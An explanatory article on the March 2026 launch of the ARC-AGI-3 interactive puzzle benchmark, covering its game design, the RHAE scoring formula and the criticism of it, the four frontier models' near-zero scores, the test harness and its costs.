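# The first ARC-AGI-3 scores of frontier AI models, March 2026

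## What ARC-AGI-3 tests and what was announced in March 2026

ARC-AGI-3 tests artificial intelligence with small puzzle games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation, released it on 25 March 2026, along with the first scores of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models available at the time). None of them reached 1%. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is dated two days later and lists four models, of which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 0.37%.

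The number drew attention because leading models were scoring around 70% or more on the foundation's previous test, while untrained members of the public could solve the new games. It has since been surpassed. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026. Models released in the autumn scored higher still.

### The foundation and its earlier tests

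François Chollet, an AI researcher, and Mike Knoop started ARC Prize in 2024 to promote a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) that Chollet had published five years earlier. In their founding statement (2025), they explained that they wanted to draw attention to basic things that people do easily and AI does not, rather than set "superhuman exam questions".

The ARC Prize foundation says on its website that artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs more than larger versions of existing models, and it chooses tasks that expose what those models lack. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes every version of the test as "easy for humans, hard for AI". A low score in the first week is therefore partly by design, and how quickly scores rise afterwards may be more informative.

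The tests are based on Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. By this definition, skill at any one task is poor evidence of intelligence, since a developer can give a system that skill with enough practice data. AGI would then be a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

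ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 benchmark, uses coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each task usually shows about three pairs of grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed. Every task has a different rule. The tasks require no language or learned facts, only what psychologists call core knowledge, the notions of objects, shapes and small numbers that children acquire before about the age of four. Two people who tried the hidden tasks scored 97% and 98%. The program that won the first public competition, in 2020, scored about 20%. Rapid progress came only in late 2024, with OpenAI's o1 and o3, early "reasoning models" that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

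ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but its tasks combine several rules or use symbols whose meaning depends on context, and people need about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. Scores on this test also rose quickly. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* reports a verified score of 77.1% for that model in February 2026, more than double its predecessor's score. AI Stats' *ARC-AGI-2*, a page that collects results from elsewhere, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 73.3% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 69.2%, the latter with a large allowance for reasoning.

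Five weeks after scoring 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, the same Gemini model scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out that the two percentages are not on the same scale. ARC-AGI-2 counts the tasks a model solves. ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of moves a model needs with the number a person needed and heavily penalizes extra moves, so a model can finish a level and still score close to zero on it.

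### Why most of the games are hidden

The foundation had begun to doubt what the high scores on its older tests meant. When it checked Gemini 3 Deep Think, a slower and more thorough version of an earlier Google model, it gave the model the tasks as plain arrays of numbers, without naming the test or mentioning colours. The model still wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC tasks conventionally show 3 as green and 6 as magenta, but the model could not have worked this out from the numbers. Chollet and colleagues concluded that it had seen a good deal of ARC material in training.

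This is good evidence for a fairly limited claim, because the practice tasks of ARC-AGI-1 have been public since 2019 and a model could have learned the colour code from them without seeing a hidden task. The foundation worried that the public and hidden tasks were too much alike. A developer can have a model invent and solve new tasks in the public style, check the answers automatically, train on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this millions of times. The hidden tasks then contain little that is new to the model, even though nobody has leaked them. Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this happened with both older tests, but they could not tell whether it was deliberate or how much it had raised the scores.

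For ARC-AGI-3 the foundation therefore kept most of the games to itself and made the hidden ones differ from the public ones on purpose. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper divides the games into three sets:

- The public set has 25 games, which anyone can play in a browser. They are easier than the rest, and the foundation does not use them for official scores.
- The semi-private set has 55 hidden games and is the source of the official scores of commercial models, including those of March 2026. Because these models run on their makers' servers, the games have to leave the foundation's hands during a test, which carries a small risk of leakage.
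- The fully private set has another 55 hidden games. The foundation keeps it for its prize competition, which offered $2 million in 2026 across the ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 contests.

That makes 135 games ("hundreds" in the announcement), chosen from 414 candidates that the foundation tested on people. Outsiders cannot inspect the secret games behind the official scores, and nearly everything they know about the format in practice comes from the 25 easier ones.

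### How a game is played

The start screen of ARC Prize's 2025 preview site gave players one piece of guidance: "You need to play the game to discover controls, rules, and goal." Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. A single picture of the grid is called a frame. The games are turn-based, so nothing moves until the player acts. The player then sees the next frame, or a short run of frames if something slides across the screen. Players can think for as long as they like between moves, so quick reflexes don't help.

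*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) formally describes a game as having a hidden state s, which each action a changes by a fixed rule T, so that the next state is T(s, a). The same action in the same state always has the same effect. The player sees only a picture drawn from s, and nobody tells the player what T is or which states count as winning.

Players have up to seven kinds of action, besides a reset. According to ARC Prize's *Actions*, four are up, down, left and right, and a fifth does something particular to the game, such as rotating or attaching an object. The other two are a click on any cell and an undo. Each game offers only some of these. The player is told which ones are available but has to find out what they do, and where clicking is possible, ARC Prize gives no hint about which cells respond. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) point out in *Graph-Based Exploration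 for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* that a player with four arrow keys has four options on each turn, while a player who can click anywhere has 4,096.

Each game has at least six levels. A level ends when the player meets its hidden condition, and the next level keeps the old rules and usually adds something new. The player's only sign of having done the right thing is that a new level appears.

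The public game ls20 shows how this works. This description is based on the 2025 preview, and later versions may differ. The first screen shows a dark grey maze from above, containing several small coloured shapes, with a row of purple dots along the top. Pressing an arrow key moves one of the shapes, so the player learns which piece they control. The purple dots disappear as the player makes moves. They show how many moves remain, and the level restarts when they run out.

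The player must reach the exit of a maze with a key of the right shape. Moving onto another object, which Rudakov and colleagues call the transformer, changes the key. The player therefore has to use the transformer to make the key match, then reach the exit before the moves run out. The second level adds pellets that restore moves. On the third, the key also has a colour, and by the eighth the player can see only part of the maze.

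People who have played video games understand much of this at a glance. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, tried to write a program for ls20 by hand and found that even reading the row of dots requires assuming that it stands for moves, stays in place and will shrink. When Sawtell-Rickson asked ChatGPT to describe the screen, it interpreted three red squares in the corner as the buttons of a computer window. They are more likely the player's lives, since the foundation mentions that the level has three.

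In vc33, another public game, the player only clicks. Switches move white tiles from one container to another, and the aim is to bring a block level with a mark of the same colour on the wall.

The individual rules tend to be simple, but there are many. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) examined the code of the 25 public games and counted 320 rules that a player needs to finish them, about 13 per game. A typical rule, from the game bp35, is that clicking a green support removes it. Even a simple rule can take a while to find. One participant in their study clicked repeatedly in the game lf52 before discovering that the arrow keys moved the platforms.

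### What the games are meant to measure

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper names four abilities. *Exploration* is getting information by acting, such as pressing keys in ls20 to see what happens. *Modelling* is turning what one has seen into a general account that predicts what will happen next, for instance that the transformer changes the key. *Goal-setting* is deciding what to aim for without being told. *Planning and execution* is finding a route to that goal and correcting it when something goes wrong. The older tests mainly required modelling, because they provided all the evidence and stated the task.

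The foundation measures the four abilities together by counting the actions a player needs the first time they play a game. It reasons that a player who understands quickly wastes few moves, and that moves can be counted the same way for people and machines. Thinking does not count as an action. Because the abilities are not scored separately, it is impossible to determine from a low score alone which of them was lacking.

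The score measures these abilities only if the games are new to the player, so the foundation gave its designers strict rules. A game may rely only on core knowledge: objects that persist and collide, basic geometry, simple physics such as gravity, and the idea that some things act with a purpose. Games may not use letters, digits, pictures of real things, or conventions such as green for "go". Their names are four-character codes, to avoid giving hints. Difficulty must come from combining rules the player has already met, and a person should be able to finish a game within about 20 minutes.

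The designers also had to make games that didn't resemble existing video games or each other's work. The foundation considers two games probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. To guard against lucky wins, it also requires every level after the first to remain unsolved after a million random moves. The first level serves as a tutorial and is held to a looser standard. In ls20, random play wins it once in 355 attempts.

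The public games are not entirely novel to players. Liu and colleagues had 64 people think aloud as they played, and in 37 of 144 completed games the players compared something in the game to something they knew from outside it. One took an object in bp35 for a teleport pipe from the Mario games. AI systems made such comparisons about as often, in 26 of 119 completed games. One likened lf52 to peg solitaire, and another likened ft09 to the electronic puzzle Lights Out. These comparisons can mislead, as the Mario one did, but they give the player a first guess about how the game works. The foundation intends the hidden games to be less familiar, but nobody outside it can check whether they are.

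### How a model takes part

A *model* here is a trained program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text in reply. Other software uses an *API* (application programming interface) to send requests to a model on its maker's servers and receive the replies. The *harness* is the software around the model that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it retains from earlier turns. The *context window* is the most text the model can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

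The context window is a constraint in these games. According to ARC Prize's *Games*, a program that connects to a game receives each frame as a grid of numbers from 0 to 15. A full grid has 4,096 numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts up to 1 million tokens, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces Gemini 3.1 Pro model for advanced reasoning tasks* (2026). If every number takes at least one token, about 240 frames fill the window. Liu and colleagues' participants, who were under no pressure to hurry, averaged about 950 moves per completed game. In a game that long, a harness that supplies frames as numbers has to drop or shorten part of the history long before the end.

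## How a score is calculated

While a model plays, the foundation counts the moves the game registers in each level. It converts these counts into a percentage called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). Three weeks after the launch, the foundation changed two settings in the formula, so it calculated the March scores slightly differently from later ones.

### From moves to a percentage

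The foundation first scores each level. It divides the number of actions a human needed, h, by the number the model needed, a. Any ratio above 1 counts as 1, and the result is squared:

level score S = min(1, h/a)²

An unfinished level scores zero. The human number is the *human baseline*, which at launch was the second-lowest number of actions among the ten or so people who had tried the game. In the *ARC-AGI-3* paper's example, the human needs 10 actions and the model 100. The ratio is 0.1 and its square is 0.01, so the model earns 1% for that level. The square makes a large difference even to moderately wasteful play:

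| Model's actions, as a multiple of the human baseline | Level score | Level score without the square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or fewer | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 44% | 67% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 11% | 33% |
| 5 | 4% | 20% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |

The case in the last row, which is the foundation's own example, would rarely occur in an official run. To save money, the foundation stopped a model once it had used five times the human number of actions on a level.

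The level scores then go into a weighted average for the game, in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on up to the last level, n:

game score = (1×S₁ + 2×S₂ + … + n×Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

In a six-level game, the weights add up to 21. A model that finished level 1 as efficiently as the human, took twice as many actions as the human on level 2 and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 × 0.25) / 21, or 7.1%. Levels come in a fixed order, so a model that gets stuck scores zero on every later level. The final score is the unweighted average of all the game scores.

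The paper gives a reason for each of these choices. The early levels count for little because a player can sometimes finish them by luck. The cap limits the effect of any shortcut that a model might find and the designers had missed. Without it, finishing a 20-action level in 2 actions would produce a ratio that outweighed the rest of the game. Scoring each level separately keeps long levels from outweighing short ones. In vc33, the sixth level takes about 50 actions and the first fewer than five, so without separate scores, five wasted moves on level 6 would outweigh everything the player did on level 1.

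The square is meant to keep blind search from scoring well, which had been a problem in a trial competition the summer before. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that the winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58%. This small neural network learned which moves change the picture and completed 18 levels in 255,964 actions, or about 14,000 per level. An early version of the scoring, which already compared actions with a human's on each level, ranked the entries quite differently than a count of finished levels would have. Rudakov's agent finished 12 levels and scored 3.64%, while Fluxonian, which used a language model, finished only 5 and scored 8.04%.

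### What 0.37% means in levels

The paper gives only a total for each model. The rough conversions into levels that follow are calculated from the formula, and the foundation did not publish them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.37% is an average over 55 games, so its game scores add up to about 20% of one game's full score (0.37 × 55 = 20.35). The first level of a five-level game is worth 1/15 of that game's score, or 6.7%, which adds 0.12 percentage points to the average over 55 games. A model could therefore score about 0.37% by finishing the first level of three such games as efficiently as the human and completing no other levels.

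The paper's formula uses five levels, but its design rules require at least six. The public games are longer still on average. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 games, and the list in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* shows between 6 and 10 in each. (One of them, cn04, had five at launch and gained a sixth in April.) The longer the game, the less its first level is worth, so the same score takes more levels:

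| Model | Score | First levels needed if games have 5 levels | 6 levels | 7 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.37% | 3.1 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 0.26% | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.25% | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 0.00% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the hidden games have the same mix of lengths as the public ones, Gemini's score equals the credit for about six first levels. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* takes a score of 0% to mean that the model never finished a level. Rounding leaves a little doubt about whether Grok finished one, since a first level finished just within the action limit would add only about 0.003% to the total.

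The figures in the table apply only if the models finished levels as efficiently as the human did. The models may instead have finished more levels, less efficiently. A level finished in three times the human number of actions earns a ninth of its full value, so a model could score 0.37% by finishing the first level of about 38 of the 55 games at that rate. The score alone can't distinguish this from finishing the first level of about four games as efficiently as the human.

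Scores this low rule out much success in the later levels of the games. A model that completed only the first three levels of one six-level game at human efficiency, and failed completely in the other 54 games, would have scored 0.52% and outscored all four models. Finishing that one game at the same efficiency would have raised its score to 1.8%.

### Objections to the formula

Criticism began on the day of the launch. In the thread *ARC-AGI-3* on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, a user called Tiberium shared a list of complaints that scaling01 had posted on X. Chollet replied in the same thread.

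One complaint was about which human the AI models were compared with. The announcement put 100% for humans beside the AI figure, which suggests that an ordinary person would score 100%. As scaling01 pointed out, the 100% only means that people had managed to solve every game. The AI figure measures efficiency against the second-best tester, and most testers would have scored below 100% on that scale.

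In an example by scaling01, a typical tester finishes 60% of the levels and needs 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best tester, for a score of 0.6 × (1/1.5)², or about 27%. A weak tester who finishes 30% of the levels with three times as many actions would score about 3%. These inputs are guesses, and the calculation leaves out the level weights, which would lower the results because people tend to get stuck on the later levels. With the weights, someone who finished two of six levels using three times the baseline number of actions would score 1.6%, about four times Gemini's score.

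Chollet answered that the baseline was "very achievable" and that even the best tester had played far less efficiently than was possible. This is a reasonable defence of the baseline as a target, but it doesn't show what an average person would score. Another user, Imnimo, asked what an imaginary AI would score if it copied a randomly chosen tester in each game, and found the AI scores hard to interpret without knowing whether the answer was 90% or 50%. After the rules had changed, momom2, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, read the foundation's graphs with an AI model's help and roughly estimated that average human performance would be between 40% and 80%.

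Critics also objected that a player gets no credit for beating the human baseline. momom2 complained that the formula therefore can't measure superhuman play and comes close to a yes-or-no test of matching the best human. That is an exaggeration, since a model that needs 1.5 times the baseline number of actions still earns 44%. But the cap has an odd effect near the top of the scale. A player who easily beats the baseline on the first five levels of a six-level game, then needs 1.5 times the baseline on the last, scores 84% for the game because the better-than-baseline play on the first five levels earns no extra credit.

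ARC Prize accepted part of this criticism. In April, it wrote that strong players had scored below 100% because of a single weak level, and that using the second-best tester as the baseline had made scores depend partly on luck. In at least one level, an early choice the player had no way of judging could make the lowest action count impossible to reach. The foundation replaced the second-best tester with the median one and raised the cap slightly. Neither problem explains much about the March scores. The cap only reduces credit for a model that beats the human baseline on some level, and models scoring below 1% can't have done that often.

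Later levels carry more weight, which lowered the first scores. The first level of a six-level game is worth 1/21 of the game. With equal weights, it would be worth 1/6, or 3.5 times as much. If all of Gemini's credit came from first levels, equal weights would have given it about 1.3%. scaling01 suspected that the foundation had chosen the weights so that it could later claim to have detected a breakthrough in AI that keeps learning as it goes. Chollet said the score should reward solving the harder levels instead of the tutorials.

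A user called famouswaffles objected to combining success and efficiency in one number, arguing that a score of 5% could come from a model that solves only a tiny fraction of the problems or from one that solves everything but takes more steps than the best humans. This is correct for a score of 5%. A model would get that score by finishing fewer than three games at human efficiency and nothing else, or by finishing every level of every game with about 4.5 times the baseline number of actions.

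### Whether squaring made the scores small

A score of 0.37% leaves much less room for the more flattering explanation, that the model finishes levels but uses too many actions. The foundation limited models to five times the number of actions a human needs "on average". If the baseline were also a typical person, say the median tester, a model that finished every level of every game on its last allowed action would score (1/5)², or 4%, on each level and therefore 4% overall.

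The launch baseline was stricter because it used the second-best tester, who needed fewer actions than the median tester. The slow but successful model would score 2% if the second-best tester needed 70% as many actions as the median tester, and 1% if they needed half as many. A score of 0.37% would require the second-best tester to have needed less than a third as many.

The public games give a rough idea of how far the second-best tester was from the median. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) compares the published baselines of 15 public games before and after the April change from the second-best tester to the median. The total rose from 9,215 actions to 10,253, which would put the second-best at about 90% of the median. Our slow model would then score about 3.2%. The comparison isn't clean, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists new versions of the same 15 games on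 the same day. The total for vc33 also stayed at exactly 447, which would be strange if the published figures simply followed the new rule. Still, even the largest change, from 216 to 350 actions in sc25, gives a ratio of 62%, about twice what the flattering explanation requires.

The square in the formula doesn't explain why the best model scored so close to zero. If the action limit is five times the baseline, removing the square would raise a score at most fivefold. A level finished at five times the baseline would score 20% instead of 4%, while a level played at human efficiency scores 100% either way. Gemini's score would then be at most 1.85%. If the baseline was only half the typical human number, a model could use up to ten times the baseline, and Gemini's score would be at most 3.7%. The foundation gave a reason for the square, although momom2 wrote that the formula punishes play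 below human level quadratically "for no reason".

Unfinished levels explain Gemini's low score. If each of the 55 games had six levels, there would be 330 in all. Assuming a limit of five times the baseline, Gemini could have finished at most about 81 of them, or a quarter, and only by using every permitted action on each one. If the second-best tester needed 70% as many actions as a typical one, the maximum rises to about 128 levels, or 39%. Gemini could have finished more than half only if the second-best tester was about twice as efficient as a typical one and Gemini used its whole allowance on nearly every level it finished. The public baselines give little support to the first condition, and the second is implausible for any player.

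The action limit itself may have lowered the models' scores. Chollet said on Hacker News that it makes "basically no difference" to the final score, because a level finished that slowly would earn almost nothing anyway. In percentage points, he is right about the level on which the model is stopped, but even a small loss matters when the top score is 0.37%. If a model would have finished the first level of every game just after the limit, and all the games had six levels, the limit would have lowered its score by 0.19 percentage points, half of Gemini's total. A model that is stopped on one level also can't attempt the next, where it might have played better. The foundation acknowledges in its paper that the limit may lead to "somewhat lower scores".

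### The robotics measure behind the formula

Chollet also defended RHAE as "pretty standard", because it was inspired by a robotics measure called SPL, or Success weighted by Path Length. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) proposed SPL for robots and simulated agents that have to find their way to a goal. A failed trial scores zero, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest possible route divided by the length of the route the agent took. The final score is the average over all trials.

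A robot that reaches every goal by a route twice as long as necessary has an SPL of 0.5, and so does a robot that reaches half of its goals by the shortest route and misses the rest. Robotics researchers have therefore worked for years with the ambiguity that famouswaffles complained about. RHAE squares the ratio, which would give the first robot 25% and the second 50%.

RHAE is harsher than SPL in this respect but more lenient in what it compares the player with. SPL compares the robot's route with the shortest possible route, which a robot cannot determine in advance in an unfamiliar building. Anderson and colleagues called SPL "a rather stringent measure", expected 0.5 to be a good result in complex new surroundings, and suggested testing people to find out what a good score was. RHAE's baseline comes from a person playing the game for the first time, so it includes the moves that person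 spent working out the rules. It is fair to call combining success with efficiency "pretty standard", but the foundation itself added the square, the level weights and the human reference.

ARC-AGI-3 scoring shares some known weaknesses of SPL. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that SPL treats all failures alike. A robot that travels 30 metres and stops just short of the target area scores zero, and so does one that never moves. Dividing a game into levels reduces this problem, because a model keeps the credit for levels it has finished, but the problem remains within each level. A model that has understood the rules but runs out of actions one move from the end scores the same on that level as a model that pressed keys at random.

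All-or-nothing success also makes the average noisy, as Batra and colleagues noted, and the effect is large when a score depends on only a few successes. In a set of six-level games, completing one more first level as efficiently as a human would have raised Gemini's score by 0.09 points, or nearly a quarter.

Batra and colleagues also warned that SPL can't be used to compare results from datasets with very different route lengths, because a robot can wander further on a long route than on a short one and still score well. Level length affects RHAE in the same way. Two wasted moves reduce the level score to 44% if the baseline is 4 actions, roughly as on the first level of vc33, but only to 92% if it is 50, as on the sixth. Comparing RHAE scores from the public and hidden games requires similar caution, since the hidden games are harder and their level lengths are secret.

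## How the four models were tested at launch

The ARC Prize foundation tested one model from each of four companies on the 55 semi-private games. The table lists the scores from the *ARC-AGI-3* paper alongside the rounded scores and costs from the first public leaderboard chart.

| Model as tested | Score in the paper | Score on the first chart | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 0.37% | 0.2% | $2,200 |
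| GPT-5.4, High (OpenAI) | 0.26% | 0.3% | $5,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Max (Anthropic) | 0.25% | 0.2% | $8,900 |
| Grok 4.20, Beta 0309 Reasoning (xAI) | 0.00% | 0.0% | $3,800 |

"High" and "Max" are settings that control how much a model reasons before it replies.

### Gemini's two scores

The paper and the chart differ on which model came first. The chart figures come from a copy of ARC Prize's first leaderboard posted on a discussion site, and show GPT-5.4 ahead. In its launch announcement, ARC Prize also gave GPT-5.4's score, 0.26%, as the result for frontier AI. Two days later, Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on AI benchmarks, still listed GPT-5.4 as the leader. But The Decoder, working from the technical paper, reported a higher score of 0.37% for Gemini.

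Rounding can explain the small differences for the other models. For example, an Opus score just under 0.25% becomes 0.25% with two decimals and 0.2% with one. Rounding can't explain Gemini's difference, because 0.37% rounds to 0.4%, not 0.2%. A score shown as 0.2% must lie between 0.15% and 0.25%, so Gemini's score is 0.12 to 0.22 percentage points higher in the paper than in the chart. If the games have six levels, a model would gain about that much by finishing the first level of two games as efficiently as the human.

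The foundation does not appear to have explained the difference. It may have run Gemini twice, or drawn the chart before the first run was complete, but both explanations are guesses. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, as of June 2026, the foundation marks missing tasks as incorrect, so an incomplete run would score too low. Gemini's first place at launch depends on the figure in the paper.

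### One run, step by step

According to the foundation's documentation of the games, the harness starts a game with a reset command and receives the first frame and a list of the actions the game allows.

All four models also received the same *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that comes before the rest of the conversation. It is five sentences long and begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The other three sentences tell the model to reply with the exact action to take, that the harness will carry out the last action in the reply, and that the whole reply will still be there on the next turn.

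These instructions don't mention that the foundation counts actions or that there is a limit on them. A model therefore had little reason to save actions, and might reasonably have tried a few extra moves to confirm a rule. The score therefore measures how efficiently a model plays without being told to.

The model can reason for as long as its settings allow before it names an action. The harness carries out only the last action in each reply, the game returns the next frame, and the cycle repeats. A model that has worked out that it must go right five times therefore still has to reply five times, and it sees a new frame after each move.

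If the player loses, the game accepts only a reset. According to a July 2026 version of ARC Prize's documentation, a reset normally restarts the current level, but it restarts the whole game if the player has not yet made a move on that level. Two resets in a row therefore send a player back to level 1.

A model had to stop when it reached five times the human number of actions on a level. The foundation set this limit because it expected that fully testing a model at a high reasoning setting could cost tens of thousands of dollars.

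The foundation gave the models no tools, such as a way to write and run code. It acknowledged that a model might still use tools on its maker's servers, where outsiders can't see it happen. Under a November 2026 version of ARC Prize's testing policy, the foundation leaves code execution off by default and declares any exception. It takes particular care to leave web search off, because a search query could leak part of a hidden game. Model providers must also agree not to retain any data from the tests. It isn't clear how much of this policy was already in force in March.

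### What the models could remember

The March paper establishes that a model's replies were carried forward to later turns. It does not specify what happened to the model's *private reasoning* (the intermediate steps a reasoning model writes before its reply, often hidden from the user) or what the harness did when the history became too long.

OpenAI published the first detailed account of the official harness four months later. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by two of the company's employees, describes the harness as they found it in July, when they were trying to understand a low score by a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness sent each frame as text. After every action, it discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of past moves and the short notes the model had put in its replies. Once the history exceeded 175,000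 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, a method called *rolling truncation*.

The 175,000-character limit is tight for these games. Even if each of a frame's 4,096 cells took only one character, it would hold about 42 frames. With a comma or space after each number, it would hold 21 or fewer. Humans averaged about 950 moves per game in the study by Liu and colleagues. In a game that long, a model would lose access to nearly everything it had done unless it kept copying its conclusions into new replies.

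The model would also have to realise that it needed to do this. It is told in the system prompt that its reply will be carried to the next turn, but not that the rest of its reasoning will be lost, or that old replies will eventually be dropped too. A model that worked out a rule in its private reasoning and then replied only "up" would have to work out the rule again on the next turn.

The March harness probably worked in much the same way, though this is undocumented. The prompt's sentence about carrying the reply forward would be odd if the harness had also kept the reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from the weeks after launch, also supports this. It mentions that GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the default tests, so the harness had no readable reasoning to copy into the next turn. It is less certain that the 175,000-character limit applied in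 March, because such a number is easy to change between versions.

ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, as it stood in September 2026, describes two kinds of reply that the harness accepts. A reply can be ordinary text that includes the name of an available action, or a short piece of structured data containing exactly one action, with two coordinates from 0 to 63 if the action is a click. If the structured data is invalid, the harness prompts the model again. The example on that page uses the version of GPT-5.4 dated 5 March 2026, which suggests that the foundation intended the same software for models of that generation. If the March harness handled replies the same way, badly formatted replies probably had little effect on the models' scores.

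### Costs and number of runs

The four runs cost about $20,100 together. Averaged over 55 games, the cost per game was $40 for Gemini, $69 for Grok, $95 for GPT-5.4 and $162 for Opus. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation paid human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed. At those rates, one human attempt at each of 55 games would cost between $700 and $980, less than any of the four runs.

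The costs are a poor measure of how much each model reasoned or played. According to its testing policy, the foundation calculates them from the providers' public prices, so a more expensive model costs more even if it writes the same amount. A model that makes more moves also costs more, since each move needs another request. Opus cost four times as much as Gemini and scored slightly lower, but the totals don't show how much of the cost difference came from higher prices, longer reasoning or longer play.

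The March paper gives one score per model and doesn't specify the number of runs. ARC Prize's later policy is to use a single run and spend no more than $10,000 on it. All four launch runs cost less than that, so there is no sign that cost cut any of them short. In September, however, the foundation published a GPT-6 Astra run that exceeded the cap, at $26,098.

If each model did play only once, the launch scores don't show how much a model's result would vary by chance. A model can choose different moves when it replays a game, and passing one first level by luck in a six-level game adds about 0.09 points. That is far more than the 0.01 points between GPT-5.4 and Opus, and slightly less than Gemini's 0.11-point lead over GPT-5.4.

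The foundation gave every model the same instructions and interface, but the reasoning settings differed. Opus ran at "Max" and GPT-5.4 at "High", and the paper lists no other settings for either. These settings can greatly affect scores. In the Standard harness, the later GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at its low setting and 62.7% at its maximum. The March scores don't show whether a different setting would have helped a model that was finishing almost no levels.

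### What Grok's 0.00% means

Grok probably finished no levels, but it was evidently producing replies, since the foundation spent $3,800 on its run, more than on Gemini's. Nearly all of that money must have paid for attempts at first levels, because a model can't reach the second level without finishing the first.

In ls20, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts. If the first levels of the hidden games were equally hard to win by chance, a player moving at random would finish an average of about 0.15 first levels in one attempt at each of the 55 games. Its most likely score would therefore be 0.00%, so Grok's 0.00% can't be distinguished from random play.

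If the games have six levels, Gemini had to finish the first level of at least five games to score 0.37%, or get further in fewer games. On the same assumption, random play would very rarely do that. So Gemini, the leading model, had learned something about a few of the games, even though it made almost no progress in most of them.

### Why every model got the same plain set-up

The foundation wants its official leaderboard to show the public how close frontier models are to human-level general intelligence. It defines general intelligence as the ability to deal with problems that a system was not designed or trained for. It therefore tries to discount any score that comes from preparing a system specifically for ARC-AGI-3.

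A developer can prepare a system through its harness by writing hints about the games into the instructions or choosing tools that suit them. The score then partly reflects the developer's intelligence. The foundation prevents this by supplying one minimal harness itself. Developers can still train a model on thousands of artificial games in the same style. To guard against this, the foundation tests models that companies sell for general use. Its later policy requires providers to earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that customers will push such companies towards models that are useful for many things.

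Before the launch, the foundation also hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested these harnesses on the rest of the public set. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. The foundation concluded that models can understand the frames in the format they receive, and that success with an engineered harness doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games.

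The second conclusion is reasonable as a warning against reading too much into a high score on one game. The first is weaker, because the Duke harness let the model run code to search and transform its history. Success on tr87 with that harness shows that the frames contain enough information to solve the game, but not that a model can extract it without code, as the official test required.

Chollet defended the plain set-up on X, The Decoder reported, arguing that a general intelligence should be able to solve a new task independently. Ordinary people manage these games without instructions or tools, so an AI that needs hand-made prompts for each new task is not yet general. This is a strong argument against harnesses with built-in strategies, but a much weaker one for discarding a model's private reasoning, if the March harness did so. A person playing ls20 remembers what they were thinking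 one move earlier, and letting a model do the same gives it no hints about the game.

ARC Prize still defended the Standard harness in September, when it began reporting scores from a second harness that keeps the reasoning. It argued that the Standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down, and that a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions. It also wanted a comparison that didn't depend on any provider's special features. But discarding earlier reasoning may handicap OpenAI's models more than models trained differently, because OpenAI trains its models to work with that reasoning still available.

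The foundation opened a separate community leaderboard for people who wanted to build better harnesses. Anyone could submit a score, and the foundation warned against treating those scores as evidence of progress towards AGI. It expected the most general ideas to eventually be built into the models, as had happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 before OpenAI built it into o1.

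### Why the official leaderboard left out the public games

In March the foundation promised never to put scores from the 25 public games on the official leaderboard. Anyone can study these games, write down the solutions and give them to a program. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying human moves. Checking for such obvious copying would not be enough, because the foundation cannot know whether the designer of a system without stored solutions had practised on the same games.

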